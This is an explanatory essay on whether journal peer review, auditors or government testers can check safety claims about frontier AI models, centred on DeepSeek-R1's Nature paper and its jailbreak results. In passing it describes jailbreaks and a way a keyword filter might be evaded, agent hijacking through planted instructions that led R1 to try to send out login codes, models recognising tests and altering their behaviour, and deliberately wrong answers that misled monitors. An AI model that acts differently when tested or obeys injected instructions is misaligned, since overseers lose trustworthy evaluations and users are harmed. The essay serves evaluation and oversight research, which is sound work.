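# Can academic peer review credibly vet safety claims in frontier model papers?

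## What peer review is and what a safety claim asserts

In peer review, outside experts chosen by an editor or conference chair assess a manuscript before publication. Almost every academic field uses it to decide what to publish, and readers outside the field often take it as a sign that they can trust a result. A safety claim is a published statement that a model is below a danger threshold, adequately safeguarded or fit for release. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, publish most of their safety claims in their own documents, without peer review. Researchers disagree about whether journals and conferences could check these claims, because the data, model and computing power needed to do so mostly stay inside the company.

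### From submission to publication

A journal editor reads a manuscript first and may reject it without review. Otherwise, the editor sends it in confidence to reviewers, usually two or three experts on the subject, who write reports. According to *Editorial process after submission*, a guide for authors from the science publisher BMC, reviewers judge whether the methods, analysis and interpretation are sound and whether the data fully support them. The editor then accepts the paper, asks for minor or major revision, or rejects it. Revisions range from rewording a paragraph to running a new experiment, and the paper may go back to the same reviewers more than once.

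Reviewers advise and the editor decides. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), allows an editor to disregard the reviewers' advice and to reject a paper even after accepting it. ICMJE also holds the editor responsible for giving reviewers all the material that may be relevant to judging the manuscript. How much of the underlying data this includes depends on the journal. Some medical editors want an independent biostatistician to analyse a trial's data before they accept the paper, while others only ask the authors to state whether outsiders may see the data. So a reviewer often works from the paper's description of the evidence, and ordinary review does not involve redoing the study.

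Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is among the largest. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set 6 May as the deadline for papers and 24 September as the date for decisions, so every paper gets the same twenty weeks. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for the main track describes the steps in between. Authors submit an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, plus references and appendices, and do not learn who the reviewers are. Each reviewer scores the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 to 6 overall. An area chair, the researcher in charge of a batch of papers, then tells the authors which points could still change the outcome. The authors may answer each review in up to 10,000 characters. After discussing the paper with the reviewers, the area chair makes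 the decision with a more senior colleague. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers without the reviewers' names.

The main practical difference between NeurIPS and a journal is how authors can respond to reviewers. A journal editor can require a new experiment before publication and wait months for it. NeurIPS authors may mention new results in their replies, but they cannot submit a revised paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission.

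The handbook also allows reviews to be shallow. Reviewers need not read the supplementary material, and NeurIPS encourages but does not require authors to submit code. Reviewers rate their own confidence from 1 to 5, and a 3 means that they are "fairly confident" but did not carefully check the mathematics or other details. The growing number of submissions makes thorough review harder. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. Anonymity is also difficult to maintain for frontier models, since reviewers can more or less tell who wrote a paper about a company's unreleased model.

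### How outside review became the norm

The historian Melinda Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, traces this system to 1831, although many people assume it is as old as the scientific journal. That year, William Whewell proposed that two fellows of the Royal Society of London should report on each paper submitted to its *Philosophical Transactions*. Whewell and a colleague were the first pair, and they disagreed so sharply about the paper they reviewed that they had trouble drafting a report both would sign.

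For the next century outside review stayed optional, and a journal could skip it without hurting its reputation. Albert Einstein withdrew a paper from *Physical Review* in 1936 because the editor had shown it to an anonymous expert. *In referees we trust?* (Baldwin, 2017), a shorter history written for physicists, reports that the journal made outside review of every paper its official policy only in the 1960s.

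Peer review spread after the Second World War partly because editors had more papers than they could handle alone, but Baldwin gives more weight to money. US federal spending on research had grown about 25-fold by 1953, and by the 1970s some members of Congress wanted more control over who received it. At hearings on National Science Foundation grants in July 1975, scientists defended peer review as indispensable, and the foundation kept most of its autonomy. American scientists then came to regard journals without systematic review as unreliable, and by the 1990s few journals in any country still lacked it.

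On this account, peer review gained its reputation from an argument about who should control public money, and evidence that reviewers catch false results played little part. A 2011 report for the British House of Commons, which Baldwin quotes, found "little solid evidence" on the efficacy of peer review. Baldwin also cites Michael Eisen, a cofounder of the publisher PLOS, who said in 2014 that review means between one and four people read the paper and saw no major problems.

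### System cards

A system card, also called a model card or model report, is the document in which a company reports a model's capabilities and safety tests at release. A typical card gives scores on public tests and describes the company's own safety evaluations, which test whether a model can or will do something harmful. It may include findings from outside testers the company invited, and it usually supports the decision to release.

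The company writes the card and chooses its contents, release date and any outside readers. No editor can reject it or delay it until the company runs another experiment. The card does have advantages over a conference paper, since it has no nine-page limit and readers get it with the model instead of twenty weeks later. A company can also do both, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-R1, the first major language model to pass journal review.

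How much these documents disclose varies a good deal. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, including system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic, technical papers from Google and Meta, and reports by outside testers. On a scale from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive), the reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the testers examined and 1.15 for explaining how. The average was only 0.35 for describing the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for describing how the company or institute selected and paid them. These gaps matter because testers with little access may miss a danger, and testers paid by the developer have a reason to be lenient. The scores measure only reporting, so an organisation that disclosed and justified having no review of its methods would earn full marks for that item.

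### Five types of safety claim

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of a safety claim. A statement counts if it concerns the safety or controllability of a highly capable general-purpose model, or the reduction of its risks to society, and if governments, standards bodies or buyers are likely to rely on it. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, the European Union AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A smaller model qualifies if the paper making the claim reports any test for certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking or copying itself, whatever the result.

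They define a safety claim as a judgement about a model, such as "The model is safe enough to release", rather than a description of it, such as "The model scores 85% on this test". In practice, they treat a number as part of a safety claim if a paper uses it in the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to argue that a model is below a threshold, adequately safeguarded or ready for release.

They then distinguish five types, which are easier to follow with a few terms defined. HarmBench is a public set of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. A red team is a group that tries to make a system misbehave. "Uplift" is the help a model gives someone beyond what they could manage without it. Constitutional AI is a training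 method based on a written list of principles. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

| Type of claim | Example | Material needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts in HarmBench | The prompts, the procedure for judging answers, the scoring guide and the exact model version |
| Alignment reduction (less bad behaviour after training) | RLHF cuts toxic outputs by 80% compared with the base model | Training settings, the reward model, the testing pipeline and the base model |
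| Red-team summary | An outside red team found no uplift above the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The test protocol, the threshold with the reasons for it, and the scope of the test set |
| Controllability | Constitutional AI makes the model refuse 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, the list of principles, the scoring guide and the model version |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope and method of the evaluation, the qualifications of the raters and the scoring criteria |

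Companies seldom publish everything in the right-hand column. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that companies almost never release reward models or red-team protocols, and argue that they disclose less as the stakes rise. Researchers who report an ordinary image-recognition result tend to share the code, the model and a fixed test set, whereas a company that says a model poses low systemic risk gives readers almost no method to follow. This ranking is a judgement that draws on two transparency surveys, not a count of each type of claim, so the overall trend is easier to accept than any particular grade.

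In April 2026, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, and the UK AI Security Institute published a separate evaluation. Even with these publications, key parts of Anthropic's risk report were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the results relevant to safety.

### Four questions that vetting can mean

Someone who asks whether peer review can "vet" a safety claim may have any of four questions in mind:

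1. Does the company report the test fully?
2. Did the company obtain the number as stated?
3. Does the test measure the danger?
4. Does "safe enough" follow from it?

A company might claim that its model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. A reader can check whether the company reports the test fully by looking for the prompts, the rule for counting an answer as a refusal, the model version, and the number of attempts per prompt. This takes care and some knowledge of testing, but no access to the model, because a missing item such as the scoring rule can be noticed from the paper alone.

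A complete and well-written description doesn't establish that the company really obtained 94%, because the scoring can still have a bug. The direct way to check is reproduction, which means getting the reported result again from the same data, code and model. Outsiders can attempt this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run, if they also have the prompts and the scoring rule. Open weights are not always enough, since the developer may keep the training data private, and checking a claim about what training achieved also requires the model as it was before that training. For a closed model, outsiders depend on the company for access to the right version.

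Even a correct 94% may be a poor measure of the danger if people who want to misuse the model would not phrase their requests the way HarmBench does. A model that refuses nearly every plain request might answer many of them after a jailbreak. Replication, which means testing the same claim with new data or a new test, can expose this problem. Scoring can also mislead. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by Panfilov and colleagues in which models responded to harmful requests with answers that sounded dangerous but were deliberately wrong. These answers fooled every jailbreak monitor that relied on the text of the answer, which made the models look easier to jailbreak than they were.

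Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. If a model refuses because it has noticed the test, a perfect reproduction will return the same 94%, and a replication may too if the model also recognises it as a test.

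Even a valid test does not settle whether a model is safe enough. A model with a 6% failure rate answers 60,000 of every million harmful requests. That may be tolerable for rude jokes but is plainly not for instructions on spreading a pathogen. Whether the model is safe enough depends on how bad the worst response would be, what other safeguards exist, and how much risk people are willing to accept. Reviewers can ask where a threshold came from and whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a question of values.

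### What makes a check credible

A check is credible if a false claim would probably fail it. Even a laborious check by experts can fall short of this standard by letting most false claims through. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that true claims pass a certain check 95% of the time. If false claims pass 90% of the time, a pass should raise the reader's confidence in the claim only from 50% to about 51%. If false claims pass just 10% of the time, a pass should raise it to about 90%. The reader therefore needs to know how often false claims pass, which can't be learned from a favourable review alone.

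A check can be credible for one question and nearly worthless for another. Close reading is a credible check on whether authors report a test fully, because a careful reviewer will probably notice a missing scoring rule. It is a poor check on whether they got the reported number the way they describe, because they would have written much the same paper if their scoring had a bug they hadn't noticed.

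## The case for journal review and what it did for DeepSeek-R1

On 17 September 2025, *Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper on a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In an accompanying editorial, *Bring Us Your LLMs* (2025), the journal's editors urged other AI companies to submit their models for review. The editors have an interest in that conclusion because they run a journal, but they gave reasons for it. Outsiders can test those reasons against the R1 case, because *Nature* also published the reviewers' reports, DeepSeek's replies and a long supplement on how the company tested the model.

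### The editors' argument

The editors point out that before R1, no widely used LLM had gone through independent review at a research journal. Companies instead published system cards, in which information flows only from the company to the reader.

In peer review, an editor who is independent of the company manages an exchange between the authors and outside experts. The authors can't choose friendly reviewers or ignore an awkward question, as a company can when it invites its own testers. That is a real advantage, but the editor can only refuse to publish the paper and has no power over the model. DeepSeek had released R1 eight months before the paper came out, so a rejection would have denied the company some prestige but left the model in circulation.

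The editors then argue that reviewers' questions force authors to justify their claims, which makes a paper clearer even when its content changes little. This argument is most convincing when a paper lacks information that the authors can supply, such as a scoring rule. It is less convincing when the authors can answer with another statement that nobody outside the company can check, as happened at one point in the review of R1.

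The editors next compare companies to pupils marking their own homework, because companies choose which benchmarks (the standard tests for comparing models) to report. A developer can also inflate a score, deliberately or by accident, by training the model on the test questions and answers. Reviewers can ask whether this happened and request results on a test the company did not pick. The editors mainly have tests of ability in mind, but companies have the same incentive with safety tests and could report only those on which their model refuses most requests.

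A company with a closed model might object that review would expose its secrets. The editors respond by citing *Nature*'s 2023 paper on Med-PaLM, Google's model for answering medical questions, whose weights Google kept private. That paper shows that a journal can review work on a proprietary model. Much of its evidence came from clinicians, who rated the model's answers for accuracy and possible harm and compared them with answers written by other clinicians. Reviewers could judge the design of that study as they would any other study with human raters, but they had to trust Google that the answers came from the model described. Google also did not claim that Med-PaLM was ready for use in clinics. The paper is therefore good evidence that reviewers can assess the methods of a company with a closed model, but much weaker evidence that they can confirm its results.

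The editors conclude that more companies should submit their models for review, because unverifiable claims about such widely used technology are a risk to society. They say that review improves trust in a study, but their evidence is the changes DeepSeek made, and they give no figures on how many errors reviewers catch.

Two researchers who welcomed the review gave different reasons in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, is a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts R1 for download. He called the paper "a very welcome precedent" and said that without a norm of sharing most of this process publicly, it becomes very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University who did not review the paper, said that rigorous review "certainly helps verify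 the validity and usefulness of the model" and that other firms should do the same. Tunstall's argument is for disclosure, which a company could provide on its own website, while Sun's stronger claim depends on reviewers having verified something.

### What the reviewers asked for

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and submitted the paper to *Nature* on 14 February. The journal accepted it on 17 July and published it two months later. Eight reviewers assessed it, compared with the usual two or three. Yu Wu, DeepSeek's head of LLM alignment, handled the correspondence with them, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025).

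Reviewers asked whether R1 had seen benchmark questions during training, which is known as contamination. In the supplement, Guo and colleagues explain that they deleted any training text that shared a run of ten words with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. They concede that the method misses paraphrased questions, so benchmarks from before 2024 may still be contaminated. They therefore added results from newer competitions, including the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), held after they had trained the model. R1 solved 75% of the problems, compared with 79.8% for the 2024 edition. The difference is less than one question on a 15-question paper, so memorised answers probably do not explain much of R1's score.

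This is the best example of review working as the editors describe. The reviewers pointed out a specific way the main result could be wrong, and DeepSeek responded with a test that could have exposed it. If R1 had been repeating memorized answers, its score on the new exam paper should have fallen sharply.

The review produced much weaker evidence on a second question about training data, which was whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. Media reports in January had said that researchers at OpenAI suspected this. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, though it acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model would have included some AI-written text. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so the reviewers could not check its statement directly. Sun found the rebuttal "as convincing as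 what we could see in any publication". Tunstall could not be completely sure, and put more weight on other laboratories' attempts, outside the journal's review, to repeat the training method. Those attempts suggested that the method works without OpenAI's data.

Reviewers also got DeepSeek to tone down language that made the model sound human. Subbarao Kambhampati, an Arizona State University computer scientist who reviewed the paper, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* (2025) that people had described such models' outputs in overly human terms. He also said that results on a fixed benchmark cannot show whether a model is reasoning or remembering. He still approved of the process, in which "DeepSeek basically showed its hand" so that others could verify and improve its methods.

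The reviewers pointed out that the manuscript had little information about safety tests and, in particular, no estimate of how easily someone could build on R1 to create an unsafe model. DeepSeek responded with a safety report of about eleven pages in the supplement. It describes the filter on DeepSeek's own chatbot and gives results on six public benchmarks and on a set of questions the company wrote itself. It also gives results in 50 languages and under jailbreaks. DeepSeek collected some of the benchmark figures in April 2025, two months after submission, so it did at least part of this work during the review.

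The safety report leaves out the estimate the reviewers had mentioned. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, or train it a little further on their own examples, and a small set of harmful examples may be enough to undo its refusals. A direct test would be to fine-tune a copy of R1 on such examples and count how many harmful requests it then answers. This is among the most important tests for a model that anyone can modify, but none of the report's five parts includes it, and the editor accepted the paper without it.

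### Safety with and without the filter

DeepSeek tested R1 with and without a filter that it calls a "risk control system." The filter checks conversations on the company's own service, but people who download the weights get the model without it.

The filter first compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, along with eleven safety standards. V3 checks the answer against the standards and identifies any it breaks, and the system uses this to decide whether to retract the answer.

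The table below gives the main results from Guo and colleagues. The HarmBench column is a safety score, so higher is better. The other columns give results on DeepSeek's own questions, first without a jailbreak and then with one.

| Model | HarmBench score | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreak | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 with filter | 89.3 | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
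| R1 without filter | 35.0 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 72.7 | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 84.0 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 83.3 | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba, open-weight) | 83.0 | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |

When R1 is jailbroken, its safety depends almost entirely on the filter. Without it, the model gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, nearly three times as often as GPT-4o and seven times as often as o1. DeepSeek notes that its rivals' figures reflect any filters those companies run, so its own filtered service is the fairer comparison with GPT-4o. But people who download R1 get it without the filter, and DeepSeek advises developers who use the model in their own services to add a similar one.

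With the filter on, R1 gave unsafe answers to 8.5% of plain questions but only 4.3% of jailbreak prompts. The jailbreak wording itself probably triggers the filter, since refusals rose from 27.3% to 87.3%. DeepSeek built the attacks by joining its original questions to jailbreaks drawn at random from a collection of 2,232, so any keywords in the questions remained. An attacker who rewrote a question to avoid the keywords might get past the filter's first step, but DeepSeek reports no test of this.

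DeepSeek nonetheless describes the safety of the open model as "moderate". The word appears in the supplement's section on languages, where unfiltered R1 scored 74.2% on direct requests without jailbreaks across 50 languages, close to GPT-4o's 75.2%. The scoring gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. Under the same scoring, unfiltered R1 would get about 14% on the jailbreak tests and GPT-4o about 58%. So "moderate" fairly describes how R1 handles direct requests for something harmful, but not how it handles jailbreaks.

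The supplement is also inconsistent on this point. A few pages earlier, DeepSeek sorts the models into tiers by their unsafe answers to plain questions and puts unfiltered R1 in the bottom tier, "relatively unsafe".

### What a careful reader can question

The clearest mismatch between DeepSeek's wording and its results concerns crime. DeepSeek writes that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on requests about illegal and criminal behaviour. With the filter, 6.6% of R1's answers in that category were unsafe, which fits the description, although the service also refused 39.1% of the questions. Without the filter, 28.9% were unsafe, the worst result of any model in the comparison. Anyone who read the sentence without the table could easily conclude that the downloadable model, which lacks the filter, was good at refusing such requests.

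DeepSeek's explanation for the low HarmBench score also looks incomplete. DeepSeek attributes the gap between R1 and other models to copyright, and gives the example of R1 agreeing to write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Reproducing a song is much less dangerous than explaining how to make a weapon, so it matters how many of the failures involved copyright, but DeepSeek does not say. R1's score of 35.0 means that it failed 65% of the test. Copyright could account for all of those failures only if about two-thirds of the requests were about copyright, and DeepSeek lists it as just one of HarmBench's four parts.

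The commentary on jailbreaks has a similar weakness. DeepSeek illustrates their effect with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose share of safe answers fell by 33.8 percentage points, but doesn't mention that R1's own share, without the filter, fell by 57 points, from 69.2% to 12.2%. DeepSeek also says that open models are more exposed to jailbreaks than closed ones because people run them without a filter. Yet Qwen2.5, which is open, gave slightly fewer unsafe answers under jailbreak than GPT-4o, which is closed, so the lack of a filter can't fully explain why 85.9% of R1's answers under jailbreak were unsafe.

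DeepSeek's scoring method also raises questions. On the six public benchmarks, it treated every automatic refusal by a filter as a safe response. That is reasonable on HarmBench, where a refusal is normally the right response, but it would be wrong on the part of XSTest that checks whether models refuse legitimate questions. DeepSeek gives R1's score both with and without the filter only for HarmBench, so readers cannot see how much the filter contributed to the other five scores.

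The in-house test also has fewer distinct questions than the 1,120 DeepSeek reports. DeepSeek's staff wrote 560 in Chinese, 20 for each of 28 topics, and then translated them into English. The translations help check whether a model behaves differently in each language, but they add no new kinds of dangerous request. GPT-4o marked the answers, and DeepSeek says that its marks agreed with human judgement more than 95% of the time in a sample. An error rate of a few per cent could blur the difference between 4.3% and 8.5%, but it could not produce a gap as large as the one between 30.4% and 85.9%.

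The choice of topics matters more for a claim about a frontier model. The 28 topics include gambling, cybercrime, religious discrimination and marriage ethics, but there is no separate entry for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek tested whether R1 would answer harmful requests, but did not measure uplift, which is how much the answers would help someone who meant to act on them.

A reader can raise all of these points from the supplement alone, without access to the model. That counts in favour of review, because reviewers' questions are a large part of why the safety report exists. But it also counts against the thoroughness of this review, since the praise for handling illegal requests remained after eight reviewers and an editor had read the paper. Most readers will never open the supplement. Nature Asia's press summary of the paper (2025) lists R1's limitations, such as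 mixing languages and sensitivity to prompt wording, but does not mention the safety results.

### The US government's test

Thirteen days after the paper came out, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published its own evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The DeepSeek models included the original R1 and R1-0528, a May 2025 update. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

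That 94% is close to the 85.9% in DeepSeek's supplement, but the two numbers measure slightly different things. R1-0528 is a later version than the model in the paper, and CAISI used different requests and a different jailbreak. CAISI also ran the downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's service, as Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The result is therefore comparable with DeepSeek's unfiltered figure, but it is weak evidence about the filtered service. Three of the American models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4, are closed, so outsiders normally reach them through their makers' services, and safeguards there may explain part of the gap.

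CAISI, which ran the tests, also had an interest in the outcome. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, responded to the results by declaring that "American AI dominates". This is a good reason to be cautious about the comparison between countries, but a weaker reason to doubt that the bare model is vulnerable to jailbreaks, because DeepSeek had already published a similar figure despite having the opposite interest.

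CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, which DeepSeek's safety report does not cover. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, and an attacker can try to hijack it by planting instructions in the material it reads. In simulations, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow such instructions. The original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, Ticong writes, compared with 4% for the American models. DeepSeek's report deals only with questions and answers, so even if it were completely accurate, a company planning to let R1 handle its email would not have learned of this risk from it.

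### The published critique

In 2026 the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* published Huimin Peng's critique of the R1 paper. Peng credits DeepSeek with real technical contributions but argues that the paper's disclosures about training data and its treatment of safety fall short of what a leading journal should require. Peng also questions DeepSeek's claims about originality and cost, and the peer review itself.

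Peng explains the objections more plainly in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an essay for the publisher's website. The DeepSeek-R1 paper's main text has a single sentence on the training data, which describes it as coming from the internet. The supplement gives detailed counts of the mathematics and coding problems, but Peng could not find where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it, or whether it raised problems of bias or copyright. Peng compares this to a chemistry paper that does not name its reagents.

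An outside assessment supports the complaint about data. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores AI developers on how much they disclose, and its assessors used the *Nature* supplement when they graded DeepSeek in December 2025. CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company zero on each of the first ten items, which cover how it acquired its data, where the data came from, and the conditions under which people produced it. DeepSeek does get the point for naming its sources of synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, and the assessors note that the *Nature* paper made clear which models it had used. The published paper therefore added some information about how DeepSeek made R1 but left the origins of the underlying data largely unknown.

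Peng calls the safety evaluation "very thorough" but objects that it is all static. DeepSeek prepared its questions and jailbreaks in advance, whereas real attackers change their approach when one attempt fails. The objection seems right, and using as many as 2,232 jailbreaks doesn't fix the problem. "Very thorough" seems too generous for a report with no test of fine-tuning. Peng also notes that the paper never discusses who is responsible when the model produces something harmful. That is a real gap too, but it's harder to blame the reviewers for it, because a paper about a training method can't settle a legal question.

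Peng wants journals to require structured data documentation and ethics review by experts from several fields, and calls for independent audits. Documentation is the easiest of these for an editor to enforce, because the editor can refuse a paper with an empty data section, just as some medical journals refuse a trial report that doesn't state whether its data will be shared.

### Whether review came too late

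R1 had been public for 240 days when the paper appeared, and people had downloaded it from Hugging Face 10.9 million times. DeepSeek had also replaced the version under review with R1-0528, which Promptfoo's *DeepSeek R1 (May 28th Update) Security Report* (2025) dates to 28 May, seven weeks before *Nature* accepted the paper on the original. The review could not help anyone decide in January whether R1 was safe to release, or in June whether to install the update.

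Other testers were much faster. Within two weeks of R1's release, Cisco and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 HarmBench prompts on it with an automated jailbreak, and the model blocked none of them. Cisco sells security products, which gives it a commercial reason to publicise weaknesses, but its result is consistent with the figures DeepSeek published in September. It also casts more doubt on the copyright explanation, because the prompts covered six categories of harm, including cybercrime and misinformation. OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers to 26% of the jailbreak prompts, as Fortune (2025) reported on 2 February, twelve days before DeepSeek submitted its paper to *Nature*.

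A company can in principle submit a paper before it releases a model, so defenders of journal review could say that the delay was partly DeepSeek's choice. But *Nature* took five months to accept this paper and another two to publish it, and few companies would keep a finished model off the market for that long while competitors released theirs. Even a company willing to wait would probably keep improving the model, and the reviewers would then be assessing a version that nobody was going to use.

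The delay matters less for claims that stay useful after a particular model is out of date. DeepSeek's paper is mainly about a training method that other laboratories still use, so a correction to its description of the method is valuable whenever it arrives. Open weights also stay in circulation, and a developer who builds a service on R1 two years after its release can still learn from the supplement that the model needs a filter. The delay therefore rules out using journals to approve releases, but it is a much weaker objection to using them to document models that people will keep running for years.

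### Whether R1 was an easy case

R1 is also unusually easy to review, because anyone with enough computing power can run it. That gave DeepSeek less reason to hide bad results. Cisco had already published a 100% failure rate for the bare model by the time DeepSeek wrote its safety report, so admitting to 85.9% did the company little harm. If DeepSeek had reported a much lower figure, others could have rerun the test and embarrassed it. The threat of outside checks may have done at least as much as the reviewers to keep DeepSeek honest.

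Open weights make such checks possible long after publication. According to NIST, when CAISI evaluated a later DeepSeek model, V4, in 2026, its staff first reran a science benchmark to make sure they had set the model up correctly. They reproduced DeepSeek's own score, which also confirmed one of the company's claims without its help.

The comparison between filtered and unfiltered results would be hard to repeat for a closed model. DeepSeek could publish both sets of figures for R1, but for its competitors' models it had only results that included the effect of any filters. Reviewers could ask one of those companies for unfiltered results, but the company could refuse or supply figures the reviewers couldn't confirm.

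R1 was in one respect a harder case than a closed model, which a company can change or withdraw if it finds a serious flaw. DeepSeek cannot recall millions of downloaded copies of R1 or make their owners install a filter. An open-weight release therefore needs stronger evidence of safety beforehand, which for R1 would have included the fine-tuning estimate that reviewers found missing from the manuscript.

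R1 was not completely open, because DeepSeek did not release its training data. This left the reviewers in much the same position as with a closed model when they asked whether R1 had learned from OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek denied it, and the reviewers had no data to check the denial.

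## The case for checking outside journals, by auditors and later critics

More or better reviewers would have found it just as hard to check DeepSeek's denial that it had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, because the evidence was on DeepSeek's computers. Some researchers conclude that journals are the wrong place to check safety claims. They would rely instead on auditors, outside bodies that examine non-public information and publish a conclusion, or on critics who scrutinize claims after publication.

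### What a reviewer cannot see

A company can mislead a reviewer without writing anything false. Suppose it runs ten tests for dangerous abilities, gets worrying results on two, and reports only the other eight. Every number in the paper is correct, and a reviewer who reran all eight tests would get the same results. R1's reviewers noticed that the fine-tuning estimate was missing, but that is an obvious thing to request for an open-weight model. Reviewers can't notice that an internal test is missing if no one outside the company has heard of it.

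A paper about one model can also be accurate and still mislead readers about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error. A company might have strong safeguards on its public chatbot while its own staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Or it might loosen a filter or give the model a new tool the week after the test. Reviewers of a paper on the chatbot would have no reason to ask about either.

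Journal reviewers can ask for more evidence, and the editor can reject the paper if the company refuses, but this gives them little leverage because the company can withdraw the paper and publish a system card instead. A company can usually turn down an audit too. The argument for auditors is that they could learn much more than reviewers once they had access, but they would still need a way to get it.

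### The auditing proposal

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify what a company says about safety and security, and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry standards. Auditors would test the model with its safeguards switched off to see the worst it could do if those safeguards failed. For some claims they would also need the model's weights. They would read internal risk assessments, incident reports and notes on decisions, and interview staff. Records of computing use would help them spot a large training run that the company had not disclosed.

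Much of this information is commercially sensitive, and some of it would help an attacker. The proposed protections come from other industries, where outsiders inspect secrets on company premises, on monitored devices and under nondisclosure agreements. If a company withheld something without good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

Audits differ in depth, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an outsider can place in the result. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

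| Level | Time and rough cost | What an outsider could believe | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Standard tests found no glaring danger in this system | The company's documents may not match its practice, and the model may have abilities that only skilled testers can bring out |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules, at least where auditors looked | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed models, sophisticated fraud |
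| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has no large undisclosed training runs and has not seriously misrepresented its safety | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The claims hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for the claims in system cards. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests but take most of what the company tells them on trust. At AAL-2, they also reproduce a sample of the company's own results and check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. They still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so an AAL-2 audit should ease suspicions of carelessness but not of lying.

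Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The levels describe what audits should catch, based partly on experience in other industries. They are not measured detection rates. Several co-authors work for organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

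### Reviewers, auditors and government testers compared

Government bodies such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already test some closed models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed. These bodies generally have more access to the model than a peer reviewer does, but much less access to the company than an auditor would.

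*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets testers send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives testers everything, including the weights, and lets them retrain the model. Most outside testers get only black-box access, often briefly. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

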